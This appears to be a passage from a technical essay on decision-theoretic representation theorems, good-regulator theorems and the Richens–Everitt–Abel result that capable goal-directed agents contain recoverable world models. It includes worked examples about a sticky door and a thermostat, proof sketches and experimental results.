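The best-known representation theorem comes from *The Foundations of Statistics*, which the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage's agent is uncertain about the state of the world and has no control over it. It cares about outcomes, and it chooses between acts. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. Suppose a robot has to reach the next room and doesn't know whether the door is jammed:

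| Act | Door free | Door jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Push the door | Arrives quickly | Never arrives |
| Take the corridor | Arrives slowly | Arrives slowly |

The theorem starts from the agent's preferences over all possible acts. They must satisfy six axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out formally. In plain terms:

1. The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences never run in a circle.
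2. When it compares two acts, it ignores any states in which they have the same outcome.
3. Its ranking of outcomes doesn't depend on the state.
4. If it would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, it would do so whatever the prize.
5. It isn't indifferent between all acts.
6. One can always divide the states into finitely many events so unlikely that changing an act's outcome in any one of them would not reverse a strict preference.

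For any agent that satisfies these axioms, there is exactly one probability function P over the states, and one utility function u over the outcomes (apart from the choice of zero and unit), such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility,

U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)).

The robot's preferences determine these numbers. We can assign a utility of 1 to arriving quickly and 0 to never arriving. Pushing the door is then a bet that yields a quick arrival if the door is free and no arrival otherwise. Suppose the robot is indifferent between this bet and one with the same two outcomes that it wins if a spinner stops in a sector covering 30% of its wheel. If the robot treats equal sectors as equally likely, its probability that the door is free is 0.3. If it is also indifferent between taking the corridor and betting on a 40% sector, arriving slowly has a utility of 0.4. Pushing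 the door then has an expected utility of 0.3 and taking the corridor has 0.4, so the robot takes the corridor.

Collecting these preferences would be difficult. Savage's acts include every assignment of outcomes to states, even impossible ones such as getting soaked on a walk whether or not it rains. Richens and colleagues point out that a policy shows only which available action an agent likes best.

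The axioms are also hard to satisfy. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery in which 33 tickets out of 100 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many of them also prefer a lottery in which 33 tickets out of 100 pay $2,500 to one in which 34 pay $2,400. The only difference between the two choices is that 66 of the tickets pay $2,400 under both options in the first and nothing under both options in the second, so by axiom 2 the preference shouldn't change. Richens and colleagues add that most current AI systems don't satisfy Savage's assumptions.

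### Beliefs about causes

Savage's probabilities apply only to states that the agent can't affect, so they don't amount to a transition function, which describes the effects of actions. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) comes closer to one. It describes the world by a set of variables, with an equation for each variable that an agent might change. An action sets some variables to chosen values and can depend on a test, as in "if inflation is high, raise the interest rate".

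Halpern and Piermont infer causal beliefs from indifference. Suppose a central bank is indifferent between raising the interest rate and raising it while also somehow fixing unemployment at 6%. The second intervention apparently adds nothing, so we can attribute to the bank a belief that the higher rate would bring unemployment to 6% by itself.

Their first axiom makes it possible to represent preferences by probabilities and utilities, much as Savage's axioms do. The other four give those preferences a causal structure:

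- The agent is certain of the equations and uncertain only about outside factors.
- Every intervention leaves each variable with some definite value.
- Setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else.
- Causes don't run in loops.

Halpern and Piermont prove that an agent's preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if it chooses as though maximising expected utility according to some causal model.

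That model may not be the only one that fits. A bank that doesn't care about unemployment would be indifferent to fixing it at 6% or any other level, whatever it believed about interest rates. The model is unique only if, in every situation the agent considers possible, each intervention passes the indifference test for just one value of each other variable. The theorem also covers only single decisions. Halpern and Piermont leave plans with several steps to future work, although a model of the dynamics would be most useful for those plans.

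### What "as if" leaves open

Both theorems conclude that the agent chooses as if it had certain beliefs. *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg, 2011) objects that a bank machine can also be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. In another example from the paper, Sherlock Holmes takes a blow to the head and acquires all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires, but his preferences stay the same. He now wants to endanger Irene Adler and thinks a certain action would do so, yet he still prefers the action that keeps her safe. Savage's theorem would still assign him his old beliefs, because it depends only on preferences.

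Ruling out such a mind requires a premise about how beliefs relate to preferences, which the theorem doesn't supply. Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds out Prediction*, calls the usual premise preference functionalism, the view that preferences largely or entirely determine an agent's degrees of belief. A more cautious view, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, is that real beliefs and desires are the best explanation of why someone's preferences fit the theorem. This is reasonable for people, who report their beliefs and act on them in many other ways. For a trained network, the best explanation depends on which mechanisms training is likely to produce, and these might include a lookup table or a set of reflexes.

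The uniqueness of P also depends on the chosen decision rule and on assumptions about the form that beliefs and utilities take, as Elliott notes. The robot above counts as giving the door a 0.3 chance of being free because Savage assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state. If the robot instead gave the door a 0.6 chance of being free but cared 3.5 times as much about what happens when the door is jammed, the two states would have weights of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and 0.4 × 3.5 = 1.4. These are in the same ratio as 0.3 and 0.7, so the robot would make the same choices, and an observer couldn't tell from them which state it thinks more likely.

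The beliefs also don't have to be true, because Savage's axioms require the agent's preferences to be consistent but don't require its actions to succeed. A robot whose preferences fit a 90% chance that pulling will open the sticky door can satisfy every axiom even if it always pulls and never gets through.

Richens and colleagues illustrate both gaps with a policy that picks every action with equal probability. The agent may be nothing more than a device that tosses a coin, but an observer can fit beliefs to its behaviour in at least two ways. If the agent values all outcomes equally, random choice is optimal whatever it believes. Savage's fifth axiom rules out an agent that is indifferent to everything, but the observer can suppose instead that the agent wants the door open and believes that pushing and pulling are equally likely to open it, which also makes random choice optimal. This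 belief is quite specific and also false, since pushing works 30% of the time and pulling never does.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) show in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that one can attribute beliefs and goals to any system. In their framework, the observer imagines an environment with a success signal that the agent can't see. If the agent's policy maximises the chance of at least one success, the observer may treat the agent as believing in that environment and pursuing that success. Every policy passes this test in an environment where success is impossible, because no other policy has a higher chance of success.

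Requiring a description under which the agent's behaviour is the only optimal one would exclude the coin-tosser, but not all such cases. McGregor and colleagues prove that the systems with a description of this kind are exactly the deterministic ones. The coin-tosser's chance of success is an average over all the sequences of pushes and pulls that the coin might produce, so wherever tossing a coin is optimal, some fixed sequence does equally well. However, a robot that always pushes meets the requirement. If every push has some chance of success until the first pull, after which success is impossible, then always pushing is the only optimal policy. The observer chose that world to fit the policy, so having a unique description is no evidence of an internal model.

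Richens and colleagues mention a variant of their theorem that recovers an agent's subjective model. It assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible by the standards of its own model, whether or not that model is correct. This is a much weaker assumption about rationality than Savage's, but Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it amounts to assuming the agent has a world model. An observer could therefore use the variant to learn what the model contains, but not to prove that the agent has one.

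### Regulators as coupled machines

Virgo and colleagues, in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, attribute beliefs on the basis of success at a task instead of consistent preferences. They treat the agent and its environment as two coupled machines. An agent in internal state x takes the action r(x). The environment, in state y, responds by moving to a new state y′ and sending the agent a sensor reading s. The agent then updates its own state. One step is therefore

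(y′, s) = e(y, r(x)) and x′ = u(x, s),

where e describes the environment and u the agent's updating. Everything is deterministic, but the agent need not see the environment's full state.

The observer chooses a good set, G, of the pairs (x, y) that count as acceptable. G can concern the environment, such as the temperature of a room, or the agent itself, such as an animal's body temperature. A regulating set, R, is a non-empty subset of G that the system never leaves once inside, meaning that if (x, y) is in R, so is (x′, y′). An agent is a good regulator if at least one such set exists, so it doesn't have to succeed from every starting point.

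A belief map, ψ, assigns each internal state x a set of environment states, which the observer treats as the ones the agent considers possible. The map doesn't give these states probabilities. The agent counts as certain if ψ(x) contains only one state, and as completely ignorant if it contains all of them.

These beliefs have to change sensibly. Someone who knows that the environment is in one of the states in a set B, takes action a and receives reading s can infer that its new state is in

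update(B, a, s) = {y′ : (y′, s) = e(y, a) for some y in B}.

A belief map is consistent if, for every internal state x and reading s,

update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)).

In words, the agent's new beliefs must include every possibility consistent with both its old beliefs and the new reading. The agent may forget information, but it may not rule out a possibility without evidence.

### A two-state thermostat

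Suppose a thermostat has two internal states, on and off, which turn the heater on and off. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. After each step, the sensor reports "cold" at 20°C or below and "warm" at 21°C or above. The thermostat turns on after "cold" and off after "warm". Virgo and colleagues suggest 19°C to 25°C as a good range for a thermostat, so let G contain every pair in which the room's temperature is in that range.

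One regulating set consists of the four pairs (on, 19), (on, 20), (off, 21) and (off, 22). From (on, 19), for example, the room warms to 20 and the sensor reports "cold", so the next pair is (on, 20). The other three also lead to pairs in the set. Reading the beliefs off this set gives ψ(on) = {19, 20} and ψ(off) = {21, 22}, and the consistency condition holds in all four cases:

| State | Temperatures considered possible | Reading | What the update leaves | New state and beliefs |
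|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 or 20 | Cold | 20 | On: 19 or 20 |
| On | 19 or 20 | Warm | 21 | Off: 21 or 22 |
| Off | 21 or 22 | Cold | 20 | On: 19 or 20 |
| Off | 21 or 22 | Warm | 21 | Off: 21 or 22 |

Each row involves some forgetting. Ideal reasoning would narrow the temperature to a single value, but the thermostat has only two states and can't store that much information.

The observer could have chosen a different regulating set. The smallest contains only (on, 20) and (off, 21), between which the system alternates forever, and an observer who uses it attributes certainty about the temperature to the thermostat at every step. The largest contains "on" with any temperature from 19 to 24 and "off" with any from 20 to 25, and an observer who uses it attributes almost no knowledge of the temperature to the thermostat. All three interpretations of the same device are consistent.

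### Why good regulation is equivalent to having beliefs

Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can consistently attribute to it beliefs about its environment according to which its goal is always met. The proof translates one description of the agent into the other.

Given a regulating set R, let ψ(x) be the set of all y for which (x, y) is in R. The system never leaves R once inside it, which means that if y is in ψ(x) and the environment moves to y′ with reading s, then y′ is in ψ(u(x, s)). Applying this to all the states y in ψ(x) that produce the same reading gives exactly the consistency condition. Each step also works in reverse.

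The goal translates in the same way. Let φ(x) be the set of environment states y for which (x, y) is in G, meaning those that satisfy the agent's goal when it is in state x. Then R is a subset of G exactly when ψ(x) is a subset of φ(x) for every x, so the agent always "believes" its goal is met. R is non-empty exactly when ψ(x) is non-empty for some x.

The theorem does not need the special assumptions of Conant and Ashby's original result or of the internal model principle, and it allows partial observability. Unlike Savage's theorem, it also guarantees that the attributed beliefs are never false while the system stays in R, because the true state y is always a member of ψ(x).

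But the agent's model is accurate because the proof sets it equal to e, the environment's real dynamics, which the observer must already know to construct ψ. The observer therefore learns nothing about the room by studying the thermostat. Virgo and colleagues add that the environment in the theorem need not be the one the agent is in. If the same thermostat would also regulate a greenhouse, an observer could equally interpret it as having a model of the greenhouse.

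### The doorstop and the detective

A doorstop keeps a door open by staying where it is. It has one internal state, one action and one sensor reading, so its belief map has a single entry, R. The theorem attributes to it roughly the reasoning that the door is in an acceptable state and can move only to another acceptable state, so there is no need to change its mind. R can be very complicated if the door's surroundings are, but the doorstop contributes nothing to it. Virgo and colleagues accept that their theorem gives the doorstop a model, but call the model trivial because the beliefs don't depend on the agent's state.

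A detective is at the other extreme. As the detective searches for clues, questions witnesses and eliminates suspects, the theorem attributes different beliefs to the detective after each discovery. Virgo and colleagues call the detective highly "intertwined" with the environment, because the detective's actions depend on what has already been discovered and also affect what is discovered next. They expect most systems to fall between the two extremes. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they don't conclude that a designer should begin by building a model.

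The oscillator that cancels a periodic wind is one intermediate case. Baltieri and colleagues show that any controller with an internal model in the control theorists' sense also has a consistent belief interpretation, but a restricted one. Unlike the doorstop's beliefs, which never change, the controller's beliefs change over time to follow the environment, but new observations never affect them.

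### Real patterns and degrees of triviality

An observer who interprets a system this way has to decide where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent's goal is, and which regulating set to use. Virgo and colleagues conclude that the attributed model is as much a property of the observer as of the agent.

Even so, not every interpretation is possible. Virgo and colleagues appeal to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that the patterns that make such interpretations possible are real. For example, no consistent belief map based on the room's true dynamics could make the thermostat's "on" state mean exactly 25°C. A thermostat that was on at 25°C would heat the room to 26°C, turn off, and next come on at 20°C, so ψ(on) would have to include 20 as well. Whoever is observing, every starting point leads to the same alternation between (on, 20) and (off, 21), so every regulating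 set contains both pairs.

Dennett's point answers the objection that the interpretation is arbitrary, but not the objection that it is trivial. The doorstop's pattern is also real, since the door does stay open. In each case the pattern belongs to the agent and environment together, so it might depend very little on the agent.

A measure of non-triviality might turn such an attribution into evidence about a network. Virgo and colleagues suggest scoring interpretations numerically but don't propose a measure. One simple candidate is how far the agent's internal state narrows down the state of the environment. With the four-pair regulating set, knowing whether the thermostat is on reduces four possible temperatures to two, a score of one bit. With the largest set, it reduces seven temperatures to six, or about 0.22 bits. The doorstop scores zero under any regulating set. The thermostat's score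 depends on which set the observer chooses, although a convention such as always using the smallest one could fix that choice.

Baltieri and colleagues' formal definition of a trivial model is another starting point. A model is trivial if the modelled system splits into two parts that don't interact and the model copies only one of them, so that the model's state carries no information about the other. A measure could express how far a given case is from splitting in this way.

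A high score on the first measure wouldn't be enough. Thobani's rock on the beach would score high, because its position and internal clock together track the waves, and so would a camera that stored its latest image and did nothing with it. A better measure would also test whether regulation depends on the agent's state. If someone holds the thermostat at "on", the room overheats, whereas moving the rock doesn't affect the waves.

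*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) explains that Dennett asks whether treating a system as a rational agent predicts its behaviour better than physics does, while the formal approach checks only whether the interpretation is consistent. For a network, one could test whether beliefs fitted to its behaviour in some situations predict its behaviour in new ones. If they did, the attributed model would have some predictive value, but a large enough lookup table could also pass this test.

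To distinguish the network from the table, a researcher would have to look for an encoded model and check that the network uses it. Virgo and colleagues' consistency condition would help, because it specifies how the network's internal states should change if they encode beliefs. But the evidence would come from measuring the network, because the theorem guarantees only that a good regulator has some consistent belief map, as the doorstop does.

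## Recovering the environment's dynamics from a capable agent's choices

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, an observer can calculate the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices. The observer can start without knowing any of these probabilities, whereas Virgo and colleagues' observer has to know how a room responds to its heater before attributing any beliefs to the thermostat. Richens and colleagues presented the result at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning as *General agents need world models*, and later changed "need" in the title to "contain".

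### Goals in temporal logic

The environment is a finite controlled Markov process, and the agent sees its full state and acts deterministically. The agent's goals are written in linear temporal logic, a formal notation that computer scientists use to specify sequences of events. The poster for *General agents need world models*, by Richens, Abel and colleagues, lists three time limits that a basic goal can have: now, next (after exactly one step) and eventually (at any later time). For example, "eventually have the door open" is a basic goal.

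Basic goals can be combined into a sequence, which the agent must achieve in order and without making up for a missed step. A robot with the goal "eventually push the closed door, and next find it open" fails permanently if its first push doesn't open the door. A composite goal is a list of sequences, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. For example, a cleaning robot that has to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order, then return to its charger, has a composite goal with two sequences. The depth of a composite goal is the length of its longest sequence.

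A bounded goal-conditioned agent is one that meets the regret bound, with failure rate δ, for every composite goal of depth n or less. This is demanding because a single goal that the agent handles badly raises δ for the whole agent.

Let p be any one of the environment's transition probabilities, such as the chance that a push opens the closed door. Theorem 1 states that the agent's policy determines an estimate p̂ with

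|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the sticky door, with p = 0.3 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.15 at depth 21, 0.05 at depth 201 and 0.015 at depth 2,001. Depth matters much more than the failure rate. Even if the agent achieves only half the best possible chance of success, the error at depth 201 is at most 0.065.

Richens and colleagues prove that when δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, as the sum of one term proportional to δ/√n and another proportional to 1/n.

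### A bet on the sticky door

The proof is a procedure for calculating p̂. To find out how often a push opens the door, the observer offers the robot two bets on its next ten tries, where a try is a push on the closed door. One bet is that the door will open at most r times, and the other is that it will open more than r times. The robot takes the first bet by beginning with a push and the second by beginning with a pull. This first move only signals the choice and doesn't count as a try. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) calls it a marker action. The robot must then make its ten tries, pulling the door shut each time it opens, and it achieves the goal if it wins the bet it signalled.

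The whole arrangement is one composite goal. Its depth is 21 because it has one marker action and two sub-goals for each try, the push and its outcome. The observer repeats the offer for each value of r and needs to record only the robot's first action.

| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r | Better bet | Failure rate that permits the other bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | More than 0 | 0.97 |
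| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 1 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than 2 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most 3 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 4 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | At most 5 | 0.95 |

An optimal robot bets on "more than r" when r is 0, 1 or 2, and switches to "at most r" when r is 3. Dividing 3 by the ten tries gives an estimate of 0.3.

A less competent robot might switch at a different point. Switching at 2 means accepting a 0.383 chance of winning when 0.617 was available. The regret bound allows this only if 0.383 ≥ (1 − δ) × 0.617, so the failure rate δ must be at least 0.38. Waiting until 4 means accepting a 0.350 chance instead of 0.650, which requires a δ of at least 0.46. So any robot with a failure rate below 0.38 switches at exactly 3, and a switch two places off requires a failure rate of about 0.82.

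The observer doesn't know p and has to infer it from where the robot switches. If an optimal robot switches at 3, p must lie between 0.259 and 0.355, because the robot would have switched elsewhere for any p outside that range. If the observer knows only that the failure rate is at most 0.2, a switch at 3 means that p lies in a wider range, from 0.240 to 0.376.

More tries give a finer scale. With 100 tries, an optimal robot switches at 30, and moving the switch by one place changes the estimate by only 0.01. The bets near the switch are also closer to even, so a smaller failure rate can move it. A robot with a failure rate of 0.2 could switch at 29, 30 or 31, and the estimate would still be within 0.01 of the truth. Theorem 1 guarantees only that it is within 0.05 in this case.

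### The proof

The general argument has five steps. Let s be the state in which the agent makes its tries (the closed door), and let N be the number of tries, so n = 2N + 1.

1. The agent can always get back to s. From every other state, there is some action with a chance of bringing it one step closer. An agent that keeps taking such actions reaches s with probability 1, however long it takes, and the goal has no deadline.
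2. The number of successes, X, therefore follows a binomial distribution. Any particular record of N tries with r successes has probability pʳ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʳ, and no policy can improve on this. To show why, Richens and colleagues imagine giving the agent an extra action that returns it to s immediately. An extra option can't lower the best achievable chance, and even with this one the chance is still pʳ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʳ.
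3. The first action commits the agent to one of the bets. From then on, its chance of success is at most the best chance for that bet. By the regret bound, the chosen bet must be at least (1 − δ) times as good as the rejected one. This holds even for an agent that might bungle its tries, because an agent that wastes some of its chance of winning has to choose a better bet to stay within the bound.
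4. Let k be the smallest r at which the agent bets on "at most r". Applying step 3 at r = k and at r = k − 1 shows that P(X ≤ k) and P(X ≥ k) are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). For an optimal agent this is ½, which makes k a median of X. For δ = 0.2 it is 0.44, so k is still near the middle of the distribution.
5. The middle of the distribution is close to Np. By a version of Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that X lands t or more standard deviations above its mean is at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same is true below the mean. With step 4, this gives |k − Np| ≤ √(Np(1 − p)/(1 − δ)). Dividing by N and replacing N with (n − 1)/2 gives the bound in Theorem 1, with p̂ = k/N.

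Chebyshev's inequality holds for any distribution, so it gives a loose bound. For many tries and a small δ, Richens and colleagues use the fact that a binomial distribution is close to a bell curve. The error is then at most about

δ√(πp(1 − p)/(8N)) + (½ + √(2π))/N.

For the sticky door with 10,000 tries and δ = 0.1, this is 0.0006, compared with 0.0048 from the general bound. The estimate in the sharper result is (k − ½)/N, which for ten tries gives 0.25 instead of 0.3.

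The general bound correctly implies that the observer's estimate has no error when the true probability is exactly 0 or 1. If a push never opens the door, the bet on "more than r" can't be won, so any agent with δ below 1 takes the other bet from the start. However, an observer with only ten tries can't distinguish an impossible event from a rare one, because an optimal agent would behave the same way for any p below about 0.067, and the estimate would be 0 in every case.

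The proof needs each of its assumptions about the environment. Step 1 would fail for a door that might jam forever, because the robot might never complete its tries. Step 2 would fail for a door that loosened with use, because p would change from one try to the next. The goals also have to allow unlimited time, so that an agent's score doesn't suffer if it takes thousands of moves to get back to s, as it might in a large environment.

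### How many goals the agent must be good at

Theorem 1 assumes competence at every composite goal up to depth n, but its proof uses only the bets. According to Nayebi, the number of bets is proportional to n × |A| × |S|², where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states. The door has eight transition probabilities, so with ten tries the observer needs about 80 bets. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* points out that the total number of composite goals grows far faster, doubly exponentially in n.

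But the bets are complicated when written as composite goals, because each order of successes and failures is a separate sequence. Ten tries give 1,024 sequences, of which 176 contain at most three successes. Richens and colleagues therefore give a second algorithm that uses goals with only two sequences. In the door example, the observer first asks the robot to choose between one success and one failure. The robot chooses failure, so p is at most ½. The observer then offers a choice between ten failures in a row, which has a chance of 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028, and k successes in a row. Two successes have a chance of 0.09 and three have a chance of 0.027, so the robot switches to the failures at k = 3. Solving p²·⁵ = (1 − p)¹⁰, where 2.5 is halfway between 2 and 3, gives an estimate of 0.276.

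*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* proves that goals with two sequences are enough to recover the environment's dynamics with an error proportional to (log n)/n, if the agent's failure rate is below ½.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, use a different bet, between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. An optimal robot prefers three openings to two and also prefers three to four, which places p between 3/11 and 4/11. In general, with N tries, their error is at most

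1/(2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ).

This bound is tighter than Theorem 1's when δ is small and N is moderate. But its second term doesn't shrink as N grows, so for any fixed δ above zero, Theorem 1's bound is tighter once N is large enough. The bets are also more sensitive to mistakes. A failure rate of 0.125 is enough for the robot to choose two openings over three.

Lu and colleagues mainly aim to certify single transitions, such as the one at the door, without requiring the agent to be competent everywhere. Their procedure needs a transition's true probability, or a good estimate from a source such as a simulator, to decide whether to certify it. It is therefore useful for auditing an agent in a known environment, but not for learning about an unknown one.

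### When the agent is wrong about the environment

Suppose a robot plans perfectly but wrongly believes that a push works 60% of the time. Offered the original bets on ten tries, it switches at 6, so the observer's estimate is 0.6, which matches the robot's belief rather than the door's real behavior. This doesn't violate Theorem 1, because the robot isn't competent at betting on the real door. When r is 5, it bets on "more than 5", which has a 5% chance of winning, even though the other bet has a 95% chance.

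Richens and colleagues cover such agents with the variant mentioned earlier, which recovers an agent's subjective model. It replaces the environment's true probabilities with those in the agent's own model on both sides of the regret bound. The algorithm and the rest of the proof stay the same, and the estimate is close to what the agent believes. The procedure therefore recovers the environment's dynamics if the agent is competent and the agent's beliefs if it is consistent, but the observer can't tell from the estimate alone which of the two it has recovered.

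Even an exact transition function leaves out some causal facts. Suppose a bell rings whenever the door opens. The transition function gives the chance that a push leads to an open door and a ringing bell, but it doesn't specify whether the door sets off the bell or the push sets off both. A robot can pursue goals in this environment without knowing which is true, but it would need that knowledge if someone disconnected the door from the bell. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that agents able to adapt to a large enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model, so adapting to new environments takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Nayebi adds that the transition function doesn't settle counterfactual questions either, such as whether the door would have opened on a particular occasion if the robot had acted differently.

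### Agents that look only one step ahead

Theorem 2 is about myopic agents, whose goals all concern the state immediately after their first action. An agent can be optimal for every such goal even if its policy is compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for each individual transition probability.

An optimal myopic agent needs only a list that gives, for each state and each set of desirable next states, the action most likely to lead there. At the closed door, the robot's list gives "push" if the goal is an open door and "pull" if the goal is a closed one. An observer can infer that pushing is at least as likely as pulling to open the door. But the same list would be optimal if pushing and pulling had the same effect, and then the chance of opening could be anything from 0 to 1. Richens and colleagues use this construction to prove the theorem for every environment they consider.

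This is consistent with the earlier corridor example, in which an observer could infer the figure of 0.3 from a robot's single decisions because a sign gave the corridor's chance of being clear. Theorem 2 assumes an observer who knows none of the probabilities, and so can compare the probability for a push only with other unknown probabilities.

In Theorem 1, repeated tries replace the sign, because the binomial distribution is the same in every environment. Even with a single try, a robot that would rather bet on the door opening than on it staying closed shows that p is at least ½. This bet already has a depth of three, because the robot has to signal its choice before it makes the attempt.

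### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested their second algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random actions, using 10 agents for each amount and giving each agent different experience. They then queried each agent with goals up to a maximum depth, set between 10 and 600, and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones.

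The average errors for three of the eleven amounts of experience were as follows.

| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Richens and colleagues measured an agent's competence by the greatest depth at which its average shortfall was at most 4%. The average error fell roughly as one over the square root of this depth, as does the bound in Theorem 1. Yet every agent violated the theorem's assumption, because each had a failure rate of 1 for some goals. Richens and colleagues conclude that the algorithm can recover an accurate model even from agents that strongly violate the regret bound.

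According to the appendix on the experiment, each agent learns a model of the transition probabilities from its experience. When it receives a goal, it calculates which option its model favours and then plans how to carry it out. The recovery algorithm had no access to this model, so the experiment does show that an agent's choices alone can be enough to recover a model. But it can't show that competence produces a model, because the designers built the agents to learn one. Lu and colleagues' agents also plan with models estimated from random experience.

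The design also explains the errors. Each agent's error hardly falls beyond depth 50, because by then the algorithm has recovered the agent's model, and the remaining error is the model's own. The environment has 100 combinations of state and action, so an agent with 10,000 steps of experience has seen each about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations typically gives an error of about 0.03, which matches the table. The final errors are also nearly inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of experience, as expected from counting outcomes. The relationship between error and competence may therefore show mainly that agents with more data have better models and can also handle deeper goals.

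The complete failures are less damaging than they sound. Suppose the robot at the sticky door can aim for either 100 failures in a row or 28 successes in a row. The successes are about seven times as likely, but a robot that believes p is 0.29 instead of 0.3 chooses the failures. Its failure rate for this goal is 0.86, although its model is off by only 0.01. Even the best policy would succeed less than once in 10¹⁴ attempts, so failing at such a goal has little to do with ordinary competence. Lu and colleagues prove a related general result. If an agent is less than optimal and its choices depend only on the goal and the current state, then for any failure rate below 1, the agent exceeds that rate on some sufficiently deep goal.

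These agents also always choose the best option according to their own models, so they satisfy the subjective version of the regret bound perfectly. This is probably why the algorithm works so well on them. It might have been much harder to recover a model from an agent that failed at the same goals for another reason, such as poor planning.

Average performance can nevertheless be enough for a proof. Nayebi returns to the bets on "at most r" and "more than r" and assumes only that the agent's average shortfall over them, δ̄, is small. If the chances of winning two bets are ½ + m and ½ − m, an agent that takes the worse one with probability w falls short by

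w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

Mistakes on lopsided bets therefore add a lot to the agent's shortfall, so an agent with a small average shortfall can make many mistakes only on bets that are nearly even. These bets are close to the correct switching point, where a mistake does little harm to the estimate. Nayebi also counts how many times the agent chooses "more than r", instead of stopping at the first switch, so one wrong answer changes the estimate by only 1/N.

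One form of the resulting bound on the average error is 1.73/√N + 1.5δ̄, plus a term proportional to 1/N. Unlike the bound in Theorem 1, this one includes a term, 1.5δ̄, that doesn't shrink with depth, so an average shortfall of 4% adds 0.06 however many tries there are. The result also covers agents that choose at random.

### Agents trained without a model

A more informative experiment would use agents that nobody had given a model. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows, Richens and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with agents that learn Q-values. A Q-value is an agent's estimate of the total future reward it will get for a goal if it takes a given action in a given state, with later rewards counting for less. These agents are called model-free because they learn Q-values directly, without learning to predict the next state.

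The sticky door shows how Q-values can contain a transition probability. Suppose the robot always pushes and gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends with the door open, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%. Being at the open door is then worth 10 and being at the closed door is worth 8.11. A push that opens the door gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 10, for a total of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. A push that leaves it closed gives 0.9 × 8.11 = 7.30. The Q-value of pushing at the closed door is the average of the two outcomes:

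8.11 = 10p + 7.30(1 − p).

The solution is p = 0.3. One goal is enough to find p here, but an observer who saw only the robot's actions would learn almost nothing from one goal. The equation used here, which relates the value of an action to the values of the states that follow it, is called the Bellman equation. Reinforcement learning normally uses experience of the environment to find the Q-values that satisfy this equation, but Letcher and colleagues start from the Q-values and solve for the transition probabilities.

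Larger environments need more equations. Letcher and colleagues prove that one goal is enough in almost all cases if the environment is finite and deterministic. If outcomes are random, recovering the dynamics generally requires at least as many goals as there are states. They also tested environments with continuous states, using far too few goals for their guarantees to apply. In one, an agent learned to move the fingertip of a simulated two-joint arm to four positions. Its Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the recovered model's error was only 0.00012. New policies trained entirely inside that model did nearly as well as possible at goals the agent had never practised, including reaching a given joint velocity. When they varied the size of the network, the agents that earned more reward also had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98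 between reward and model error.

These results are much better evidence than the 2025 experiment that training can produce a recoverable model without anyone designing one. They are less surprising given that training pushes the Q-values to satisfy an equation that contains the true dynamics. That may also be why inaccurate Q-values could give an accurate model, since the model's accuracy depends on their errors being consistent from one state to the next. The method needs the Q-values and the reward functions, whereas Theorem 1 uses only the agent's choices. The method also doesn't apply to agents that learn a policy without learning Q-values.

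## What a recovered model shows about the inside of an agent

It is the observer who calculates the transition function, whether from the agent's choices or from its Q-values. Premise 4 is that a model recovered this way is the internal model people mean when they talk about trained networks. A very simple agent is enough to cast doubt on this premise.

### A lookup table that satisfies the theorem

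In the earlier bets on ten pushes at the sticky door, a first push signals "at most r" openings and a first pull signals "more than r". The robot can place these bets perfectly by looking up its moves.

| Situation | Action |
|---|---|
| First move, r is 0, 1 or 2 | Pull |
| First move, r is 3 or more | Push |
| Any later move, door closed | Push |
| Any later move, door open | Pull |

The recovery algorithm returns 0.3 for this robot, as it does for a planner. But the table contains no probabilities, and the robot never predicts what a push will do or compares possible futures.

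Whoever writes the table doesn't need to know or estimate the probability that a push opens the door, either. They could play each bet 100 times with each first move and keep whichever move won more often. The two moves are closest at r = 2, where their chances of winning are 0.62 and 0.38, and even there this method picks the right move more than 99.9% of the time.

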